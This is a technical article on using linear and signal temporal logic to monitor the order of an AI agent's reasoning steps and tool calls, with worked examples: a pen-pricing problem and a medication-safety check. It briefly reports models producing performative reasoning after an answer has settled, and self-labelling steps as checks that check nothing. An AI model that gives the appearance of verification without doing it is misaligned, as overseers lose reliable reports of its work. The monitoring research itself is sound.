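# Linear Temporal Logic and Signal Temporal Logic for Checking the Order of Reasoning Steps in AI Systems

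## What it means to check the order of a model's reasoning

Linear temporal logic (LTL) and signal temporal logic (STL) are formal languages for stating rules about sequences. An LTL rule concerns which events happen and in what order. For example, it can require a check before any answer, or require that every opened file is eventually closed. An STL rule concerns a number that changes over time, and it can set limits on the number's size and on how long it stays within them. Computer scientists developed both for software, circuits and control systems. Researchers have since applied them to AI systems built on large language models, because the output of such a system is also a sequence, which may contain sentences of reasoning, searches, calculations and an answer.

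### How a model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network computes a probability for every token that might come next, given the text so far. Software then picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a user who asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" gets a high probability, and once it is part of the text, "Darwin" does. The process stops when the model generates a special token that marks the end of the response. GPT, Claude and Llama all work from left to right like this, and Jurafsky and Martin stress that such a network predicts each word only from the words before it.

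The same loop produces written reasoning. In chain-of-thought prompting, a user puts worked examples with intermediate steps into the prompt, and the model writes its own steps before it answers. Developers now train models to write such steps by default. The steps can help because an intermediate result, once written, affects the probabilities of everything the model writes after it.

An agent is a language model that can run other programs. Its developers give it a set of actions to write, such as a search or a calculation. When the model writes one, known as a tool call, the surrounding software executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Jurafsky and Martin reprint a run in which an agent has to find out what, besides the Apple Remote, can control the program that Apple designed the remote for. The agent searches for the remote and learns that the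 program was Front Row. It then searches for Front Row, gets only a list of similar titles, picks the right one, searches again, and answers that keyboard function keys can control the program.

The record of one such run is a trace, and its units are steps. How large a step should be is up to whoever does the checking. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, a framework for checking agents that use tools, record each step as a tool's name, the arguments the agent gave it, the result that came back and the step's position in the run. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, also consider plain text, where each sentence can serve as a step. Take a model that solves a word problem in six steps: setup, derive, check, revise, derive, answer. It sets the problem up, derives a result, checks it, corrects a mistake, derives the result again and answers. To check the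 order of this trace is to ask whether the list of six labels fits a rule. It fits "no answer before a check". (Getting from raw text to labels is a problem of its own.)

A left-to-right model writes its reasoning steps in the order they appear on the page, and each step can draw only on the text before it. A check written after the answer therefore cannot have shaped the answer. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that left-to-right models are markedly less accurate when the prompt asks for the answer before the reasoning. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) explains that the model has to commit to an answer before it has written the reasoning that would inform it.

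Diffusion language models are the exception because they start with every position blank and fill the positions in over several rounds, not necessarily from left to right. In *Thinking Out of Order*, these models kept their accuracy whichever order the prompt asked for, because they tended to settle the reasoning early and leave the less certain answer until later. However, *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) reports that a diffusion model can make its final answer permanent before it has settled the reasoning that appears above it. Checking the order of such a model's reasoning would require a log of when it filled each position, since the finished text does not show this.

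### A check that comes too late

Elkoussy and Perez use a medical case to argue that order matters even when the answer is right. In their view, a clinical agent that skips a required contraindication check is not correct, even when its recommendation is correct. A contraindication is a fact about a patient, such as an allergy or another medicine they take, that makes a drug unsafe for them.

An assistant may check a patient's record only after giving advice. Suppose a patient asks for something for back pain. In one run, the assistant opens the patient's record, finds nothing that conflicts with ibuprofen, and recommends it. In another run, it recommends ibuprofen, then opens the record and finds no conflict. The two runs contain the same steps and give the same correct advice. A grader who looks only at the advice, or only at whether a check took place, will pass both.

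The difference matters for the next patient, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, which makes ibuprofen dangerous. If the warfarin appears only in the record, an assistant that recommends a drug before opening the record has the same text as it had for the first patient, so it is just as likely to recommend ibuprofen. It was right about the first patient by luck. An assistant that opens the record first at least has the warfarin in its text when it chooses a drug. So we can learn something about untried runs from the order of steps in a run that went well.

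An assistant that checks late can still take back its advice, but models do this less often than one might hope. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what reasoning models write after they first reach a candidate answer. This later text took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the dataset, and improved accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. Most of it confirmed the answer the model already had. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 314 runs in which a model kept writing steps after its answer probabilities had settled. There were 1,704 such steps, and the answer did not change during them in any run. This result deserves some caution because the study selected these runs with a detector for this sort of empty continuation. Both results also concern a model rereading its own reasoning. Opening a patient's record brings in facts the model did not have, so I expect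 that to overturn an answer more often.

System designers have handled the problem in different ways. *Medication counseling with large language models* (2026) describes a system in which one component questions the customer and lists the contraindications, and another then uses the list to find safe pills. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a clinical agent that proposes a drug before other components audit the proposal. If the audit fails, the drug is added to a list of banned ones and the agent tries again. This seems sensible, provided that no proposal reaches the patient before the audit, but the system would still break a rule against naming a drug before the check. A better rule would forbid sending out a recommendation before the check, so whoever writes the rule has to distinguish naming a drug from recommending it to the patient.

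Even a well-chosen ordering rule doesn't check whether each step is correct. The assistant could open the wrong patient's record, find no conflict there, and recommend a drug that harms the patient who asked, and its trace would still pass. In the six-step trace, the check might be just the words "that looks right", and the second derivation might contain a new arithmetic error. Elkoussy and Perez therefore combine their ordering rules with other kinds, such as rules that a call must have the right arguments or that everything the answer cites must appear in some tool result.

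### Where the two logics came from

LTL goes back to Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). The usual methods of the time judged a program by the result it delivered when it finished, which doesn't work for an operating system, because it normally keeps running. Pnueli adapted tense logic, a branch of logic about statements whose truth changes with time, and concentrated on two notions. Invariance means that something holds throughout a run, and eventuality means that one event always leads sooner or later to another, as a request to an operating system should lead to a response. Pnueli mentioned the question of how soon the response comes but set it aside. Later logics added time limits, and in 2004 Maler and Ničković introduced STL, which also compares measured quantities with thresholds. A typical STL rule requires that after a trigger a signal drop below 1 within 600 time units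 and stay there for at least 300. Maler recalls in *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification* that the first motivation for STL came from analog and mixed-signal circuits.

Most of the LTL evidence comes from language-model agents that call tools, while most of the STL evidence comes from confidence scores attached to written reasoning. Good results with one logic therefore don't yet show that the other works well.

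### Three things that "checking a model" can mean

Checking a model against a rule can mean determining whether a particular trace obeys the rule, how often the system's traces obey it, or whether every trace the system could produce obeys it.

Suppose a hospital has logged 200 runs of its assistant, and the check came before the recommendation in every one. The hospital then knows that these 200 traces obeyed the rule, but it knows less about how often the assistant obeys it. A system that breaks the rule in 1% of runs would still have about a 13% chance of completing 200 runs without a violation. The logs also don't prove that every possible trace obeys the rule, though a single violation would have proved that not every trace does.

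Runtime verification deals with individual traces. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define it as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. A program called a monitor reads a finite trace and returns a verdict. It can check a recorded trace or follow a run as it happens. Following the run is useful in practice with agents, because the monitor can check a tool call the model has proposed before the software executes it.

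Maler points out that a monitor works with any black box that generates traces, so it requires no information about how a trace was produced. This matters a great deal for language models. Alamdari and colleagues consider companies that build products on a model without access to its weights or source code. Such a company can still read what the model writes. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* notes that coverage is limited, since the verdict holds only for the trace at hand.

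One can measure how often a system obeys a rule by running a monitor over many traces and counting those that satisfy it. This is close to ordinary testing, and the rate depends on which prompts are sampled. Maler observes that people always fall back on simulation once a system becomes too complex to verify, "with or without renaming it as statistical model checking".

Model checking proper takes a mathematical description of a system and determines whether every run the description allows satisfies the rule, whereas a monitor checks a single run. The name misleads people because "model" is used here in the logical sense, in which a sequence is a model of a formula if it satisfies the formula. Maler suspects that biologists who hear the term think of testing whether a scientific model makes sense, and AI readers will naturally think of testing a language model. Running a language model on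 500 prompts and counting violations is not model checking in the logician's sense, because it covers only the runs that were sampled.

Model checking works best on systems with a finite and manageable number of states, and even in finite systems the number often grows too large. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 10 to the power of 500 different texts of just one hundred tokens, far too many to check one by one. A proof about all of them has to either treat enormous sets of texts at once or concern a simplified description of the system. Leucker and Schallhart warn that a real implementation may behave slightly differently from the verified description, and they recommend monitoring the real system even after a successful proof.

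## Dividing a model's output into labelled steps

A monitor reads a list of labelled steps, but a language model writes running text. Before checking a rule, someone has to decide where each step ends, which labels to use and what assigns them. Any of these choices can change whether a trace passes. The table fills in the six-step trace with invented text. In this example, the model has to work out how much Mia pays for 40 pens if a shop sells them only in packs of 12, at 3 dollars a pack.

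| Step | Label | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | setup | Pens come in packs of 12 at 3 dollars a pack, and Mia needs 40. |
| 2 | derive | 40 ÷ 12 is about 3.3, so she buys 3 packs for 9 dollars. |
| 3 | check | 3 packs hold only 36 pens, which is too few. |
| 4 | revise | Rounding down was the mistake, so round up instead. |
| 5 | derive | 4 packs cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars. |
| 6 | answer | Mia pays 12 dollars. |

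### Where a step ends

Prose doesn't come divided into steps, unlike tool calls, which the surrounding software has to recognise individually to run them. *TRACES* (2026), which labels reasoning steps to stop a model early, lists the usual ways to divide prose: split it at sentences or paragraphs, have the model write special marker tokens, or prompt a model to do the splitting. It finds no consensus in the literature on what a step is.

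Most researchers split a model's output at blank lines, which reasoning models write without being told to. Liu and He (2026), in *ConfSpec*, define a step as the text up to a blank line. This suits software that has to act during a run, as theirs does, because it can detect the end of a step as soon as the blank line appears. But a blank line can also fall inside code, a derivation or a list of cases. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) therefore splits only at blank lines that follow a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025), which uses blank lines itself, acknowledges that researchers have done little to validate any of these methods.

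For most ordering rules, cutting too rarely does more harm than cutting too often. Suppose a model writes this as a single paragraph: "Mia pays 12 dollars. To check, 4 packs hold 48 pens, which is enough." Cut into sentences, the trace has an answer followed by a check, and it breaks the rule "no answer before a check". Cut at blank lines, it has one step that is both an answer and a check. No earlier step contains an answer, so the trace passes. One could tighten the rule and demand a check in some earlier step than the answer, but that would also reject a paragraph that checks first and answers second. An extra cut, by contrast, usually just turns one check into two. (Rules about the very next step are an exception, since an extra cut can put something in between.)

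Paragraphs that mix types of step are fairly common. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, labelled a large collection of mathematical reasoning, mostly by machine, and found that 82.2% of paragraphs contained one type of step, about 16% contained two and 2% contained more. On a sample of 100 traces, splitting the text by sentence instead of by paragraph raised the share of single-type pieces from 73.2% to 89.0%, but it also raised the number of pieces to label per trace from 112 to 182.

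Pattern-matching programs tend to make the harmful error of merging separate steps. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared a program that looks for transition words with a language model, GPT-5 Mini, whose divisions served as the reference. Over 545 traces on science questions, 91.5% of the program's pieces matched, 8.4% were too coarse and fewer than 0.1% were too fine. The average trace had 62 pieces, so about five per trace combined separate steps. The program deliberately merges pieces shorter than 100 characters, and every line of Mia's trace is shorter than that.

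Some researchers merge steps to save computation. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which measures how much each step influences later ones, caps traces at 100 steps, so a trace of 140 steps becomes 60 single steps and 40 pairs. Merging loses the order of the two steps within each pair, so an ordering rule could not be checked there.

A language model can place the boundaries according to meaning, provided that it doesn't alter the text. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) first cuts the text at sentence ends and line breaks, and the model then decides only which of those cuts begin a new step. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, had GPT-5.4 copy the trace out in pieces and told it that the pieces must join up to give exactly the original. A program can verify this by joining the pieces and comparing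 the result with the original. Without this check, a model that tidies up the text as it copies could drop an answer that was stated too early, and the order check would then miss the fault.

Developers can also have the reasoning model mark its own steps. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a model to do this with examples that start a new step whenever the work moves from solving to verifying. Rules about checks need this boundary most. A stricter output format can also require a type for every step, so that software can read both the boundary and the label directly. However, the labels can be wrong because they come from the model being examined, which can label a step "check" even if it doesn't check anything.

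### Choosing the labels

The vocabulary should contain every event that the rules mention and few others. Pardinas and colleagues used eight types to study how training had changed the reasoning of a 15-billion-parameter model. Five correspond to the labels in Mia's trace: problem setup, forward reasoning (derive), verification (check), backtracking (revise) and final answer. The other three are subgoal setting, in which the model announces an intermediate target; backward chaining, in which it works back from the desired result to what must hold; and a leftover type for repetition and filler.

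Their instructions to the classifier, again GPT-5.4, distinguish verification from backtracking. Finding that 36 pens are too few is verification, even though the result fails the check, and deciding to round up instead is backtracking. A rule such as "no revision without an earlier check" depends on this distinction. Chen and colleagues use seventeen types in five broad groups, but the groups alone are too coarse for this rule because one of them, reflection, includes both checking one's work and adjusting one's strategy.

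Checks and revisions are rare. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, verification made up 5.3% of the original model's steps and backtracking 5.6%. Another 21.4% were repetition or filler. After training, verification rose to 8.1% and backtracking to 6.4%.

Pardinas and colleagues label each step with only its dominant type. This works for counting types but is risky for checking order, because when a paragraph gives an answer and then checks it, the label records only one of the two events. Chen and colleagues let a step carry every label that applies.

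### The labelling function

Alamdari and colleagues give a formal definition that allows several labels per step. Let I be the set of possible inputs to the system, O the set of possible outputs and P the set of atomic propositions, which for Mia's trace is {setup, derive, check, revise, answer}. A labelling function is a map

L : (I × O)⁺ → 2ᴾ

where (I × O)⁺ contains every non-empty finite sequence of input–output pairs and 2ᴾ contains every subset of P. So L takes the whole history up to the current step and returns the set of propositions that hold there. When a model reasons in prose without interruption, the inputs after the first are empty. Given the first three steps of Mia's trace, L returns {check}. For other histories it could return two labels or none.

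L needs the history because the label for a piece of text can depend on what came before it. "4 × 3 = 12" is a derivation at step 5, but it would be a check if the model had already reached 12 and were testing it. L is defined without access to later steps, which a monitor following a live run would not have yet.

One of the Apriel types, the final answer, doesn't meet this standard. The classifier's instructions define it as "always the last productive step", and nobody can tell which step is last until the run is over. The definition also has an order built into it. If a model announces 12 dollars, checks it and announces it again, the first announcement is not the last productive step, so the classifier should give it another label, and the labels no longer show that the model answered early. For an ordering rule, it would be better to label as an answer any step that presents a value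 to the user as the solution, wherever it occurs. Step 2 of Mia's trace names a price without presenting it to the user as the solution, just as a step can name a drug without recommending it.

### Exact labels and judged labels

For a tool call, the labelling function can be a few lines of code that look up the tool's name. These labels show exactly which tool the agent called, but not whether the call made sense. For prose, a person or a language model has to decide which label applies.

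Alamdari and colleagues measured how well language models label steps, but the steps were agents' actions rather than written reasoning. The agents delivered packages in a logistics puzzle (IPC-Trucks), cooked in a text game (TextWorld) and ran simulated experiments (ScienceWorld). Programs with access to the simulated world supplied the correct labels.

| Labelling model | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
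|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These are not the newest models, and stronger ones may do better. But in the logistics puzzle the smallest model is about as accurate as the largest, so a stronger model may not help there. This is probably because the puzzle's rules concern, for example, which areas of a truck are free. That depends on all the loading and unloading so far, while the prompt asks the labeller whether the current action satisfies a proposition. Accuracy on prose could be higher or lower than any of these figures.

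### How much a wrong label matters

Even rare labelling errors add up over a long trace. If a labeller is right about each step with probability 0.98, and its errors are independent, it labels a whole 50-step trace correctly with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. For Mia's six steps, the probability is 89%. For a trace of 139 steps, the average length of those Chen and colleagues collected from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, it is 6%. To label a whole 50-step trace correctly 90% of the time, a labeller would need an accuracy of about 99.8% per step.

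Real errors are probably not independent. A labeller that misreads a certain phrase will tend to misread it every time, so its errors will cluster in the traces that contain the phrase. At the same average accuracy, more than 36% of traces would then have no labelling errors, and the rest would have more errors each on average.

A trace with a wrong label can still get the right verdict. With five labels and one label per step, there are 24 ways to mislabel exactly one step of Mia's trace. Only six of them change the verdict on the rule "no answer before a check": labelling step 1 or step 2 as an answer, or giving step 3 any label other than check. Once the labeller has recognised the check at step 3, the labels on later steps cannot affect this rule. A labelling error can also hide a real fault. If a run goes setup, derive, answer, and the labeller mistakes the derivation for a check, the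 run will pass.

Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a labeller is good enough. In the original Apriel model's traces, a labeller that missed every check but labelled everything else correctly would be about 95% accurate, yet its labels would make every trace with an answer appear to break the rule.

A better test has people label a sample of traces and compares their labels with the automatic ones, type by type. One common measure is Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The automatic labeller of Chen and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.811 against experts when all the labels were pooled, but only 0.594 when every type counted equally. It did worst on rare types. These figures may overstate the agreement, because the experts corrected labels that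 the system had already filled in, and people may let a plausible suggestion stand. It would be safer to hide the machine's labels from the annotators. Since the labels are used to reach a verdict, the test should then run the rule on both sets and count how often the verdicts differ.

### Uncertain labels

A labeller can report a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL* (Herd, Kelly and Stolle, 2026) replaces each true-or-false proposition with three numbers that sum to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations in favour and s against, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). If six of eight independent annotators called step 3 a check and the other two disagreed, the label would be 0.6 belief, 0.2 disbelief and 0.2 uncertainty. The temporal operators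 then combine these values along the trace, and a threshold, such as a belief of at least 0.8, turns the result into a verdict.

The method of combining evidence can decide whether a rule holds. In one example from Herd and colleagues, an agent is confident that its situation is safe until a brief misclassification lowers its confidence. With two of the methods, the combined belief stays above 0.8 and the rule "always safe" holds, but with another it drops below 0.8 and the rule fails on the same trace. Herd and colleagues treat the method as a setting for the user to choose, and they have tested the logic only on synthetic traces.

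The logic is a poor fit for reasoning steps because it treats a proposition as a lasting hypothesis, such as an obstacle in the road, about which evidence accumulates. A check may occupy only one step in fifty, and the other 49 steps are not evidence against it. The logic also lacks the "until" operator, which it would need to express "no answer before a check". A cruder approach would work better. It would mark the doubtful labels, evaluate the rule with each of them set both ways, and send the trace to a person only if the verdict changes.

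### Steps that happen in parallel

Every trace so far has been a single sequence of steps, but when several agents work at once, some pairs of steps have no definite order. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, defines a partial order in which one event is earlier than another only if the same agent performed it first or a chain of messages leads from it to the other.

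Bollig's example is a code review. One agent runs tests, another looks for security problems, and a third, the committer, decides whether to merge a change. The tests pass and the committer receives the result. A further test then fails, but the committer merges the change while the message about the failure is still on its way. A monitor that reads a single log, sorted by the time of sending, would find the failure before the merge and block the merge, even though the committer could not have known about the failure.

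In Causal Past Logic, a condition on a decision can refer to another agent's latest event visible to the agent making the decision. The committer may merge if, as of the test agent's latest visible event, the tests have passed and have neither failed nor restarted since. It must also confirm that the result is for the version it is about to merge. In the example, the condition holds and the merge goes ahead. Every message carries a count of the events its sender knows about from each agent, along with the current truth values of the relevant formulas. Bollig gave a computer-checked proof that each agent's monitor computes the right value from this information. In the code review, monitoring took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message.

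Judging whether the committer acted properly on the information it had requires the causal order. The plain log is better for finding out whether a faulty change got through, because it records a failure that the committer's own view leaves out.

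## Writing ordering rules in linear temporal logic

Once every step has its labels, an author can write a rule about order as a formula. LTL formulas start from atomic propositions such as check and answer. They combine these with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and with temporal operators, which refer to other steps. Two temporal operators, X for "next" and U for "until", are enough to define the rest. The grammar is

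φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

where p is any atomic proposition and each φ can be any formula, so formulas can nest to any depth.

### What the operators mean

A formula is true or false at a particular step, and a trace satisfies a rule if the formula is true at step 1. In the original logic the sequence of steps never ends, and the operators have these meanings:

| Formula | Name | True at step i when |
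|---|---|---|
| p | | p is one of the labels of step i |
| X φ | next | φ is true at step i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some step k from i on, and φ is true at every step from i to k − 1 |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at some step from i on |
| G φ | always | φ is true at every step from i on |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ is true, or G φ is true |

F φ is short for true U φ, and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ. "From i on" includes step i itself, so F check is true at a step that contains a check. In φ U ψ, φ doesn't have to be true at the step where ψ becomes true, so a step that both answers and checks can satisfy "no answer before a check". The stricter rule (¬answer) W (check ∧ ¬answer) requires a check in a step before the first answer.

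A language model's trace is finite. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examined what the same formulas express on finite traces, and their version is called LTLf. On a trace of n steps, "from i on" means from i to n. Most of the table stays the same, but X needs a separate definition at step n, which has no next step. In LTLf, X φ is false at step n for every φ, while a second operator, weak next, is true there for every φ. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) defines weak next as ¬X¬φ, which is equivalent to X φ on an infinite sequence.

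The choice between X and weak next matters when a run stops early. Mia's trace satisfies the rule G(revise → X derive), which requires a new derivation immediately after every revision. If the model had reached its length limit right after step 4, the trace would have ended on a revision, and the rule would have failed with X but passed with weak next. X is better for runs that are supposed to be complete, while weak next is fairer when something else cuts the run short.

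Some formulas have different meanings on infinite sequences and finite traces. On an infinite sequence, G F answer means that answers keep coming forever. On a finite trace, it means only that the last step is an answer, because F answer must be true at every step, including the last, which has no steps after it. Copying formulas from a textbook on infinite sequences is therefore risky. An author who wants to refer to the last step can use ¬X true, which is true only there. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) calls such a formula "last".

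A common alternative to LTLf, from automated planning, handles the end of a trace by repeating the last state forever and then applying ordinary LTL. Bauer and Haslum study it in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*. The two readings give different results for the rule "never two answers in a row", G(answer → ¬X answer). Mia's trace passes in LTLf, since nothing follows step 6. If the last step is repeated, another answer follows the one at step 6, and the trace fails. Anyone using a ready-made tool needs to know which reading it implements.

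### Operators for the past

X, U, F and G look forward. Three more operators look back:

- Y φ ("previous") is true at step i if there is a step i − 1 and φ is true there.
- O φ ("once") is true if φ is true at step i or at some earlier step.
- φ S ψ ("since") is true if ψ was true at some step k up to i, and φ has been true at every step after k, up to and including i.

Past operators don't increase what a rule can express about a whole trace, but they often bring the formula closer to how people think. "No answer before a check" can be written as (¬answer) W check with forward operators or, equivalently, as G(answer → O check) with a past one. The second formula starts from the answer, as a reviewer would, and requires a check at or before that point.

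*Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* covers rules that use only past operators and apply at the end of the trace. Converting these rules into an automaton, the kind of machine that many monitors run, also takes exponentially less computation than converting general LTLf rules.

### Common patterns

Authors rarely have to invent a formula from nothing. In 1999 Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett published a collection of patterns that recur in specifications, each with a formula whose gaps the author fills in. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, build on that collection for robots. The same patterns work for reasoning steps:

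| Pattern | Formula | In English | Mia's trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | F check | There is a check | passes |
| Absence | G ¬revise | There is no revision | fails at step 4 |
| Precedence | (¬answer) W check | No answer before a check | passes |
| Response | G(revise → F derive) | Every revision leads to a derivation | passes |
| Chain response | G(revise → F(derive ∧ F check)) | Every revision leads to a derivation and then a check | fails, with no check after step 5 |
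| Absence after | G(answer → G ¬derive) | No derivation after an answer | passes |
| Absence between | G((check ∧ F answer) → ((¬revise) U answer)) | No revision between a check and the answer | fails at step 4 |

For tool-calling agents, Elkoussy and Perez use the response pattern in G(search → F cite), which requires every search to lead eventually to a citation. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a system that keeps such agents to a company's written procedures, uses the "absence after" pattern for a travel policy that forbids booking a flight on a route once a distance check has returned less than 500 km for it.

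The last pattern in the table includes F answer so that a trace that checks its work and then stops without answering doesn't fail. The pattern applies to every check separately, so a model that checks, revises, checks again and answers breaks the rule, because the revision lies between the first check and the answer. That makes it a poor rule for reasoning, where checking again after a revision should be enough. It suits cases where the first event begins a period when some action is forbidden. For example, an assistant shouldn't send outside messages between opening a confidential file and closing it.

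Process mining compares the event logs of organisations with the procedures they are meant to follow. Researchers in this field turned such patterns into a language called DECLARE. Elkoussy and Perez credit it to Pesic and colleagues (2007) and took it as the direct motivation for their own rule language. A DECLARE user picks a template such as precedence or response and fills in two activities, and LTLf defines the exact meaning. De Giacomo, in the talk *Logic, Automata, and Games in Linear Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, describes the approach as giving the rules that a process should satisfy, "and nothing else", so any order the rules don't forbid is allowed. This suits language models well, since two sound solutions to the same problem can proceed quite differently.

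### Two rules for Mia's trace

Mia's trace (setup, derive, check, revise, derive, answer) satisfies (¬answer) W check, because steps 1 and 2 are not answers and step 3 is a check.

But the check at step 3 examined the first result, 3 packs for 9 dollars, and found it wrong. The model then derived a new result, 12 dollars, and nobody checked that one. Whoever asked for "no answer before a check" probably meant a check of the answer the model gives. A second rule gets closer to this by requiring a new check after a revision:

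G(revise → ((¬answer) W check))

G requires the part in brackets to be true at all six steps. It is true at every step except 4 because those steps aren't revisions, and an if–then statement is true whenever its first half is false. Step 4 is a revision, so (¬answer) W check must hold from there on. Steps 4 and 5 are neither answers nor checks, and step 6 is an answer, so the rule fails at step 6.

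An extra check between steps 5 and 6 would fix the trace. Unfortunately, so would an extra check between steps 4 and 5, where the model might confirm that rounding up is the right method before it has worked out the new price. The 12 dollars would still go unchecked, and the second rule would pass. What matters is whether anything new has happened since the last check, and this is easiest to write with a past operator:

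G(answer → ((¬(derive ∨ revise)) S check))

At every answer, there must have been a check, with no derivation or revision since. This formula covers the first two rules and also rejects the trace with the badly placed check. It doesn't ask for a check after every derivation, which would be unreasonable in a long solution. One check after the last derivation is enough. (Whether that check covers the whole solution or only its last line is beyond the labels.)

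### Rules that pass because nothing happened

In a proof, we often assume something for the sake of argument and later discharge the assumption, meaning that we end the part of the argument that depends on it. A sensible rule, written G(assume → F discharge), is that every assumption gets discharged. Mia's trace satisfies this rule only vacuously, because the model never assumed anything, so the first half of the if–then statement is false at every step.

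That verdict is fine if the problem needed no assumptions. But the rule would also pass if the labelling function failed to label an assumption, if a label was misspelt, or if the function's vocabulary had no label for assumptions, as with the five labels of Mia's trace. In each of these cases the rule passes on every trace, and a table of results would show 100% compliance.

Precedence rules have a similar weakness, because a model that never answers satisfies a rule against answering too early. Anand and colleagues ran into this with travel agents that must check the distance before booking. An agent that checks the distance and then stops satisfies the rule, and the agents in their traces often never booked anything. They therefore used F to add a separate requirement that a successful booking eventually happens.

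That remedy works only when the event ought to happen, and not every solution needs an assumption. When the event is optional, it is better to report the verdict along with the number of times the trigger occurred. If 500 traces all satisfy G(assume → F discharge) but only four contain an assumption, the result is evidence about those four traces.

### Mistakes people make

Even small formulas are easy to get wrong. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a talk whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They surveyed students on a logic course and researchers who had used LTL before. When participants translated English sentences into formulas, 47% of the students' responses and 28% of the researchers' were wrong. Translating formulas into English was easier, with error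 rates of 23–24% for students and 15% for researchers. Participants could check a formula's syntax but were not supposed to test its meaning, and tools that test meaning might have prevented some errors.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out G. For the second rule on Mia's trace, this gives revise → ((¬answer) W check), which looks almost the same as the correct formula but applies only to step 1. Step 1 is the setup, so the formula passes vacuously, as it would on any trace that doesn't open with a revision.

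Some participants added an operator instead, writing G(x) U y where they needed x U y. The formula (G ¬answer) U check requires that, at every step before the check, there is no answer at that step or any later one. Mia's trace would fail because it has an answer at step 6, three steps after the check. Other participants mistakenly took the second half of an if–then statement to refer to the next step rather than the same one. If every step has a single label, G(revise → check) fails on every trace that contains a revision, because no step can be both a revision and a check.

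Strong until (U) requires its second condition to hold eventually, while weak until (W) doesn't. About half of the 57 students in one round overlooked this requirement when translating formulas into English, as did 9 of the 11 students in a later round. On a trace that contains an answer, (¬answer) U check and (¬answer) W check agree. If the trace has neither an answer nor a check, as when a model declines the task or runs out of space, U fails and W holds. Dwyer and colleagues use W for precedence. Schön and colleagues use U, which makes sense for a robot that should stay out of an area until it reaches a goal, because it is also supposed to reach the goal. For reasoning traces I would use W, and add F check if a check is required.

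These surveys concerned infinite sequences. The follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, also tested the finite version and found that experts made mistakes with it too.

### Translating rules from English

Since people find this hard, researchers have tried having language models write the formula. Early results were poor. For *nl2spec*, Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023) asked five experts for sentences that would be difficult to translate and collected 36. OpenAI's Codex translated 44.4% of them as the experts intended. The low score was partly due to the sentences themselves. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), who tried the same set with small models in *LTLGuard*, found that one sentence, ending "it allow two timestamps to recover", was too garbled to have a clear meaning.

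Translation requires getting the logical structure right and matching phrases in the sentence to propositions the system knows, which is called grounding. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, VLTL-Bench, that tests these two tasks separately. In its warehouse setting, for instance, a system has to recognise that a "long chair" is the object named bench. When the sentences contained placeholders such as prop_1, the best system translated 100% of them correctly. When it also had to do the grounding, it scored between 46% and 60%, depending on the setting.

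Even those lower scores may be too high. In the warehouse setting, the best grounding method matched all the phrases in a sentence correctly only 13% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with an overall score of 46%. The overall scores are almost identical to the results of a weaker test in the same study. That test only checks whether a formula accepts one good trace and rejects one bad one, so a wrong formula can pass it.

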